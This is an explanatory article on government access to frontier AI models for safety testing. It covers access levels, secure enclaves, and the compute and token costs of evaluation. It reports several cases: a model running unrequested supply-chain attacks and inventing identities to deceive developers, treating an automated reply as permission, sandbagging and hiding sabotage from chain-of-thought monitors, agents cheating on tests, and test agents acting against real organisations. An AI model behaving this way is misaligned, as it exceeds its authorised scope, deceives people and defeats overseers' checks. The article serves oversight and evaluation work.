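# Government computing, national laboratories and model access for the oversight of frontier AI

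## What a government needs to examine a frontier model itself

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. A few companies build these models and also run most of the tests of what they can do, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or coach someone through making a dangerous pathogen. Governments want to know this too because they are responsible for public safety, and the easiest evidence for them to get is the developer's own account. A government's ability to check that account itself depends on practical things such as staff, chips, secure rooms and permission, and it differs from country to country.

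Officials can oversee a model without access to it by reading the documents that developers publish about their new models, which give test results and describe safeguards. This costs a government almost nothing, but readers see only the tests that the developer chose to run, and they cannot repeat them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results.

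A government can also rely on an outside auditor whom the developer pays. American policy leaned this way in September 2026, when leading AI companies agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, October 2026). Such an auditor has access to the model, but the developer is the customer. Large companies can limit an evaluator's access or drop the evaluator altogether, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

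In 2023 the UK government gave several reasons for the state to test frontier models itself. It said that a public body is free of commercial pressure and can use secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that no company may see, and that officials who have worked with a technology write better rules for it. One drawback is the cost. Another, which tends to get less attention, is that a testing body can be independent of the companies and still depend on its own government. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the leaders of the American testing centre now answered informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others thought that the centre might gain standing and money from the move.

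### Three public bodies

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as the successor to its Frontier AI Taskforce. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and both names are abbreviated to AISI. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests leading models before and after release. It is not a regulator. Its founding paper ruled out declaring any system "safe" and left release decisions to others, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) its staff again said they did not want to mandate requirements.

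The American counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and on 3 June 2025 the Trump administration announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In late September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks in late November 2026 included making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and looking for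 hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and no permanent leader that November.

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024. Unlike AISI and CAISI, the office is a regulator. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, which allows it to evaluate a model itself.

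People often confuse these testing bodies with computing centres. A national research computer serves scientists and firms who apply for time on it, and a testing body is at most one of its users. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute claimed priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of compute in the country's AI Research Resource and its programme for still larger supercomputers. But a testing body may get access to an unreleased model and hardly need such a machine. Time on the machine gives a scientist chips but no unreleased model, so opening a new supercomputer does not by itself give a country any ability to test frontier models.

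### What the testers are running

A frontier AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting the weights to improve the model's output. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. After training, a computer can use the finished weights to calculate an output from an input, a process called inference. The model produces text one token at a time, each about the size of a short word, and companies charge by the token.

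Compute, short for computing power, is commonly measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, so a job that occupies 50 chips for 20 hours takes 1,000 GPU hours. Examining a model mostly involves inference, with perhaps a little further training, so a government does not need to own a cluster nearly as large as the one the developer used to train the model.

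Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model. Most leading American developers therefore keep their weights secret and let customers use their models only remotely, on computers they control. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights are published.

An agent is a model that a surrounding program calls repeatedly, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, until it has finished a task or used up its budget. Much of what worries governments about AI now concerns agents. They are harder to test than chatbots, which stop after answering, because one attempt at a task can run to hundreds of steps.

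Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, which simply asking it a question often fails to reveal. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, lists the usual methods: wording the prompt well, adjusting settings such as output randomness, giving the model extra training on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and building software around it that supplies tools or repeats a query. Testers can also overstate the model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps one set of tasks for tuning and another for the test.

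### One examination from start to finish

A testing body first needs access to the model, which for an unreleased model requires the developer's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary. The United States and the United Kingdom rely on consent. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. These versions matter because the ordinary model refuses dangerous requests, and testers learn very little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past it.

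Developers can withhold a model for reasons that have nothing to do with the testers. Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, though American bodies had access. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said of this access that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

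Next the testers set up the model or a connection to it. If the model is open-weight, they can download the weights and run them on government chips, though they may not have enough chips. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, without any agreement with Z.ai. If the model is closed, the weights normally stay with the developer and the model runs on the developer's chips. The testers then lack privacy, because their questions pass through the developer's computers and the developer could train its next model on them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore asks for guarantees that the company will not log its tests. AISI also keeps its work with companies secret by giving each company and each pre-release exercise a code name and restricting knowledge of it to a named list of staff.

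Tests should be ready before the model arrives. AISI writes and reviews them in advance, and even drafts the form of the report, because there is no time to do so once testing begins. Testers start with a threat model, which sets out who might do what, through which steps, and where an AI system would help. They then design several kinds of test around it. Question sets need few resources and cover many topics. Agent tasks often take the form of a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent must find data hidden in a target computer system. Experts also spend days probing a model by hand. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only, for example, an internet search.

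All this takes specialists, and some of them need security clearance, since modelling a biological or cyber attack realistically draws on information that governments keep secret. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, a November 2024 post, AISI said that building its tests had taken thousands of hours. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by June 2026. Limited time and staff restrict how many models a testing body can examine, and in February 2024 the AI Safety Institute acknowledged that it could not evaluate every model that companies released.

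The testers then run each test many times, because a model's output varies by chance and a single run can mislead in either direction. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to attack. For this comparison, in July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models 122 times in total. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, strayed outside the limits of the test in one of its 35 runs. If 1 in 35 is the true rate and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no such behavior in ten runs is (34/35)<sup>10</sup>, or about 75 percent, so a tester who stopped at ten would probably have reported that the model stayed within the limits.

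The length of each test run matters as well as the number of runs. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the usual limits on how much compute an agent can use changes both its measured capability and the apparent pace of frontier progress. A testing body with a small token budget will therefore tend to underestimate the capabilities of the models it tests.

At this stage, a government may lack a closed test environment. In the July exercise, AISI isolated the agents from its own systems but left them access to the open internet, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, after making the changes set out in its *Building a more secure environment for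 evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic now requires outside testers to use hardened environments with no internet connection, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. A government without a suitable environment may therefore not get the model at all.

Judging the results is difficult. To mark answers to large sets of open-ended questions, the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a second AI model with a marking scheme written by experts, and checks its marks against those of human experts. The scores then need a baseline, either people doing the same task or earlier models. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task establishes a lower bound on a system's abilities. A failure is harder to interpret, because the ability may be absent, the elicitation may have been poor,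 or the budget may have been too small. AISI also raises the possibility that someone might manipulate a system to fail particular tests.

An agent can pass a test by cheating, without showing the skill being tested. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of agents, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake on the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss. Even when an agent succeeds, somebody with the right expertise therefore has to read what it did, step by step, or at least a good sample of it.

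This asymmetry limits how far a state can check a developer's claims. If a company says that its model cannot carry out a certain attack, a government test can refute the claim with one clear success, but it cannot confirm the claim by failing. A failed attempt shows at most that competent people did not succeed with a given amount of effort, access and time.

The last step is the report, and time is short because the findings must reach the developer before a release to affect it. In its 2024 scheme, AISI sorted tests into tiers. Light, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting; tests with some manual work took one to two weeks; and a full examination by experts took several weeks. These figures date from before agents could work for many hours on one task, so they are probably too low now. A developer who hands over a model ten days before launch has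 in effect chosen the light tier, which AISI itself rated as low in accuracy. Testing can start sooner on an earlier version that resembles the final model, though AISI called it an open question how similar the two must be.

Developers and officials see more of the results than the public does. The AI Security Institute has said that it cannot release everything because some findings would help an attacker. In the United States, CAISI has stopped publishing even the assessments it used to release. Members of Congress began to ask why in August 2026, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as publishing no research.

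## Levels of access to a model and what each can reveal

What an examiner can conclude about a model depends on how much access the developer gives. Researchers usually classify access using three terms from software testing. Black-box access means only sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access allows an examiner to inspect or alter its weights and internal activity. These terms are too coarse for a government negotiating access. For example, testing a model with its safeguards on and testing it with them off can both be black-box access, but a tester learns very different things from the two.

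### The public product and early access

Anyone can open an account and examine a released model, along with the developer's standing instructions, content filters and usage limits. This access can show how the product behaves for the public and expose flaws in the software around the model. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and computer tools for its user. The team had some early access, which helped it understand the system's architecture, and later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. It first thought the product's defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

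The developer risks little at this level, since the examiner sees nothing that a customer does not. But the public product is a poor guide to the most a model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails can hide the model's real limits and that usage caps can stop testers from making enough attempts for a statistically meaningful result. Any dangerous capability that testers find is also already available to customers.

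With black-box access before release, the developer gives testers a private connection to the model. This is enough to rank models on a fixed set of tasks. On expert-level cyber tasks set by AISI, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 percent, against 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they may miss a failure that only an unusual prompt triggers.

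The main burdens on the developer here are staff time and possible delay to the launch. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

### A version with its safeguards off

Developers guard against misuse of a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by adding classifiers, separate filters that read requests and answers and block harmful ones. A safeguards-off version may lack either or both of these protections. Testers can get a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse, or the ordinary model with its classifiers disabled. The latter may still refuse, and a careless tester could mistake the refusal for inability.

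Testers can use a version of the model with its safeguards off to find out what a criminal could do after getting round the protections. By running the same requests with the filters on and off, they can measure how much the filters stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details such as the filters' design and known weaknesses. Results from a safeguards-off version do not show how dangerous the product will be in ordinary customers' hands, and quoting them as if they did exaggerates the danger.

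The developer is giving out access to a model that a dishonest evaluator could use for a real attack. Honest evaluators can also have accidents, as AISI did in its July 2026 exercise with the filters off. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet.

### Reading the chain of thought

Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Customers often see only a summary, partly because a rival could train its own model on the full text. An examiner who gets the full text can better tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, refused, or deliberately underperformed, which testers call sandbagging.

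Reading a model's chain of thought helps only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, controls its chain of thought better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. These findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and OpenAI saw no evidence of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. The company still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

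### Training the model further

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. The examiner uploads the examples, the developer's computers adjust a copy of the model, and the examiner tests the result without receiving the weights. The developer has to agree not to screen the examples, because an examiner testing for dangerous abilities will upload dangerous material.

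Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and it can show whether a safeguard survives tampering. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous data from the training set. The filtering worked, but fine-tuning could sometimes undo it, which testing the unmodified models would not have shown.

The results need careful reading because training can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. If a model succeeds after training on thousands of worked examples, the tester has learned what a well-equipped attacker could train it to do, but much less about what it could do before. The danger for the developer is that the examples and the methods for bypassing safeguards could leak.

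### Internal activity and the weights

The most limited form of access to a model's internals is to its log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. They let testers measure rare answers with far less sampling. If a model gives a certain one-word answer once in a thousand times, a tester who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.95. A tester with log-probabilities can get the answer's probability from a single query. The advantage is smaller for agents, because their runs can reach the same outcome through many different texts.

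Deeper access includes activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing each token, and gradients, which show how a small change in any of the model's numbers would alter the output. With gradients, a tester can search automatically for inputs that make the model fail. With activations, the tester can train a probe, a simple detector for patterns that accompany, say, lying or sandbagging. These tools can reveal behaviour that a tester would never see in the outputs. However, a probe's reliability depends on the examples used to build it, and a pattern that accompanies lying in one setting may not do so in another. Deeper access also increases the developer's risk. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that activations and gradients might let someone recover parts of the model, or even its weights.

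An examiner who receives the weights can do all of this in private, as often as needed. But the examiner needs hardware that can run the model, and nobody can recall a copy that leaks. Governments have this access mostly to open-weight models, which trail the frontier. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testers can therefore practise white-box methods on fairly recent models, but not on the frontier models that worry them most.

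### On the developer's premises

Even with access to the weights, an examiner needs documents, logs and interviews to learn which data the developer left out of training, what it found in its own tests, and how its staff use the model before release.

Developers can share very different amounts of this information. In an example of limited sharing, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. With the fullest access, an examiner would read complete internal reports and the transcripts behind them, and could therefore see whether a reassuring score came from a weak test. AISI has also attacked frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which customers cannot access, and published early lessons in July 2026.

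Examiners who visit several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries handle this risk with reading rooms, escorts and screened staff. Examiners still depend on the company to show them the right files. A short visit makes this worse. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators given only a few days will probably not get through the extra material.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

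AISI tested Astra before its release on 3 September 2026 and published the results on 28 September. It wanted to know whether the model would carry out supply-chain attacks on systems that its instructions had put off limits. In a supply-chain attack, someone inserts harmful code into software that others will install. AISI ran the tests in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). During the attacks, it invented identities to deceive software developers. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets outside that list.

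The percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs per model. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time. GPT-5.5's lack of attacks would be weaker evidence, because 48 runs without an attack are compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 6 percent.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who saw only the model's actions could have attributed this to an honest misunderstanding.

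Someone testing the public version could not have measured any of these rates. OpenAI built its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so they would presumably have stopped many runs, and the tester could not have told whether a low score was due to the model or the safeguards. The testing would also have begun only after customers had the model.

OpenAI had itself tested whether models exceed their authorised scope, and reported that Astra did so in 0 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, in 48 percent. AISI's results put the two models in the opposite order. Both results can be right because the tests differ, but a government with only OpenAI's figure would have got the wrong impression. OpenAI did disclose independent evaluations with similar attacks in its system card, but left them out of the launch announcement, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply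 Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out. On 9 September OpenAI added to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says the main limitation of its result is simulation awareness, because Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation. Such signs are hard to remove. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that had worked out the institute's name from inside a closed environment, despite countermeasures. Access to activations might help if testers could find a reliable internal sign that a model represents its situation as a test.

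### The dispute over black-box access

The best-known argument for deeper access dates from early 2024, when outside audits of leading models consisted mostly of sending prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that there are too many possible prompts to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Testing with prompts alone had also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, and it does not let auditors study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper concluded that closer scrutiny requires deeper access, and that auditors should always state what access they had.

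*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access. Black-box testing shows how the system actually behaves, works for any kind of model, and poses less risk to the developer. Whether an audit needs more access should depend on the context.

To test for dangerous capabilities, testers usually need only a good safeguards-off version of the model, rather than access to its weights. Results from 2026 support this. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists weaknesses in the exercise. For example, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting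 position than AISI intended, but access to the weights would not have fixed either problem.

The two camps also disagree partly because they define the levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count model versions without safeguards, raw chains of thought and the ability to switch filters off as black-box access, so the complaint about filters doesn't apply under this newer definition. They class fine-tuning as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues reserved it for testers with full or nearly full white-box access.

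The reply is much weaker when a test finds nothing, because a failed attempt does not prove inability. A model that sandbags would fail just as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and OpenAI's findings on Astra suggest that the chain of thought might not reveal the sandbagging. On open models, white-box methods have proved most useful for this kind of problem. But as far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, outside evaluators had not tried them on closed models as of January 2026, so their value there is extrapolated from open ones.

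A government can therefore usually show that a model is dangerous if it has a version without safeguards and enough time. To reassure the public, it should ask for more access, and permission to fine-tune is probably the best next request. Fine-tuning tests for both sandbagging and poor elicitation, and the developer doesn't have to hand over the weights. Charnock and colleagues consider this level of access clearly feasible for developers today.

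### Secure remote access

When a model is examined, the developer wants to protect the weights and the tester wants to keep its questions private. The simplest compromise is an interface through which the tester can run almost any operation on the model, including fine-tuning and measuring its activations, but cannot copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. This protects only the developer, because the tester's questions still reach the developer's machines in readable form.

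A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, can hide the tester's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. The two sides first agree on the software that will run inside and on the results that may leave, such as a score for each topic. The developer then loads the model. The enclave issues a signed statement of exactly what it contains, which the tester checks before sending questions that only the enclave can decrypt. The model answers them inside the enclave, the agreed software marks the answers, and only the agreed results leave.

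In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data that its owners cannot share, on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreement does not show that CAISI has examined a frontier model in this way. Charnock and colleagues thought in January that tools for such confidential evaluations still needed to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to use. Enclaves, for example, required all parties to be online at the same time.

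Even if the tools improve, the tester will have to take some things on trust. The tester relies on the chip maker's claim that the enclave is sealed. The signed statement identifies the file in the enclave but doesn't establish that the file is the model the company means to sell. If the arrangement releases only scores, the tester also lacks the step-by-step records needed to catch an agent that cheats. The parties could agree to release those records as well, but doing so would show the tester more of how the model works.

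### Matching the tested and the released model

A developer may keep training a model after testers have started, and may change its filters or standing instructions up to the day of launch. Longer testing leaves more time for such changes. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the tested version is too different from the one customers get. A developer can also change a model after launch and keep the same name. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at their launch.

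A tester can check whether the released model is the one it tested by using a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if any number in the file changes. The developer gives the tester the hash of the tested weights and publishes the hash of the released ones. If the hashes match, the files are identical, but the tester still has to trust that the developer runs that file on its servers. Verifying this would require an on-site inspection, enclaves in the commercial data centre, or a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a stated model produced an answer without revealing the weights. Such proofs are still hard to run for models of this size. If the hashes differ, the tester knows only that something changed, and the change could be trivial.

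The other check is to repeat part of the test after release. If the released Astra still attacked in 29.2 percent of runs, the probability of ten runs without an attack would be only 0.708<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 percent, so even a small retest would reveal a large improvement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, at 6.3 percent, ten runs without an attack would be more likely than not even if the model hadn't changed, so they would be little evidence of improvement. The retest has to use the released weights with the classifiers off again, because the classifiers would affect the result. Testers also need continued access to the version they first examined, so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in their own set-up.

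## The computing power and engineering that one examination takes

A testing body pays by the token when it tests a model on the developer's servers, and pays for chips when it runs an open-weight model itself. In both cases it also pays for staff, which for some tests costs far more than the computing.

### Paying by the token

The bill for remote testing is a simple product:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

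Developers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so the two costs must be calculated separately. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* listed a price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If testers gave this model one hard task and allowed ten attempts of 100 million tokens each, with 90% of the tokens being input, the total would be $5,600. The 900 million input tokens would cost $3,600 and the 100 million output tokens would cost $2,000.

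A hundred million tokens is far more text than any agent writes. The number is so high because the program around the model resends the whole history of the task at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent takes 400 steps, the final history is only 400,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 80 million tokens of input. Developers store this repeated text and charge less for it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for stored input, a twentieth of the normal price. If 90% of the input in the example came from storage, the bill would fall from $5,600 to about $2,500, not counting any charge for storing the text.

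Actual bills can be much lower. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), agents attempted part of the institute's private set of cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. The average run cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60. At Opus 5.5's list price, a run that used the whole allowance in the same nine-to-one mix would cost $280. Some of the difference arises because agents stop early if they find the answer, and the models tested were priced differently from Opus 5.5. But a $60 run that used all 50 million tokens would have cost $1.20 per million, well below the list price of fresh input, so stored text probably accounts for much of the saving.

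One run is therefore cheap, but a test needs many. AISI's full set of narrow cyber tasks contains 71, and the institute attempts each one five times, for a total of 355 runs per model. At $10 a run, these cost about $3,600. If every run used its full 50 million tokens at Opus 5.5's undiscounted price, they would cost nearly $100,000. A testing body that budgets from list prices could be wrong by a factor of almost 30, and it can only find out by running a small trial first.

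### How the token budget changes the score

The easiest way to save money is to stop each attempt sooner, but this also changes the result. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by giving six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than published tests usually allow, on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. When an agent's history grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary so the agent could continue. The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual limit and the new one.

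| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
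| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gain differed greatly between models. Budgets still matter in software engineering, where the gains were small but the usual limits are already high. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25 percent, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, the models stopped improving almost at once, perhaps because they either knew the answer or didn't, though the marking or the set-up could also be responsible.

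Larger token budgets keep improving results on cyber tasks for longer than on other tasks. AISI found that about 8 percent of its cyber tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds a few points, the next gain of that size takes another 10 million tokens, and the one after that takes 20 million. All ten models that AISI ran on these tasks were still improving at the 50 million limit, so even the scores at that limit understate what the models can do.

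The token limit in a test affects officials' estimates of how capable models are and how fast the danger is growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. AI Security Institute staff had tracked the horizon for an 80 percent success rate with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When they raised the limit to 50 million, the estimate for the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year also became about 60 percent steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

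The 14-hour estimate is somewhat uncertain because it exceeds the longest task the agents attempted, which takes a person 12 hours. The direction of the change is much better established than its size.

Low token limits reduce agents' success most on long tasks. AISI found that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, in both cyber and software engineering. As a rough guide, a task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. No model finished "The Last Ones", a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have made even the most capable model fail.

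Testers also have to decide whether to use the tokens for one long attempt, which long tasks need, or for several short ones, counting the task as solved if any of them succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that splitting the same allowance into ten attempts raised the share of questions solved from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63 to 65 percent on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse. Scores also rise if the software tells the agent whether its answer is right and lets it try again. That is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can see whether the break-in worked, but less so for open-ended biology questions that have no quick check.

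A testing body that cannot afford the largest token budget for every task can plot the score against the tokens used and see whether the curve has flattened. If the score is still rising at the limit, the report should present it as a minimum. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, which would save a lot of money if it worked.

### When most attempts fail

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March study, proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the budget for each attempt is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. An economical attacker would choose the budget at which cost per success is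 lowest. A government worried about hostile states should also test with larger budgets, since a state may not care about economy.

In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI describes a test in which five models tried to solve 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch reports that one model's run cost roughly $20,000, which is consistent with 68 attempts at $300 each ($20,400). Testing all five models would then have cost up to about $100,000. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

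Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the software around the model. Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. The 14 successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but the total came to more than $15,000 per success. Epoch also made 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved.

A solution costs a few hundred dollars, but a tester who doesn't know in advance which problems a model can solve must also pay for the failed attempts. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so testers would have missed them under the original limit, although the changes in set-up may also have helped the model. A testing body searching for dangerous capabilities may likewise spend most of its money on failed attempts.

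The models in the Erdős test had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof, so Epoch did not have to pay mathematicians to mark hundreds of attempts. Few tests of biological or chemical danger can save money this way.

### Running the model on one's own machines

A government that has a model's weights can avoid the developer's servers, provided that the weights fit into the memory of its chips:

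memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes during training and release a version that uses one byte per parameter for everyday use.

The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, so at one byte each the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Chips with 80 gigabytes of memory are still common in research computers, and 13 of them would hold the weights and almost nothing else. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and more if several agents run at once. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a testing body would in practice need two servers. Newer chips have more memory, and Mistral's own examples run the model on eight of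 them.

The formula can be checked against an older model, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters and should need 675 gigabytes at one byte each. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* confirms that the one-byte version runs on one server with eight H200 chips, which together have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 1,350 gigabytes and therefore a second server.

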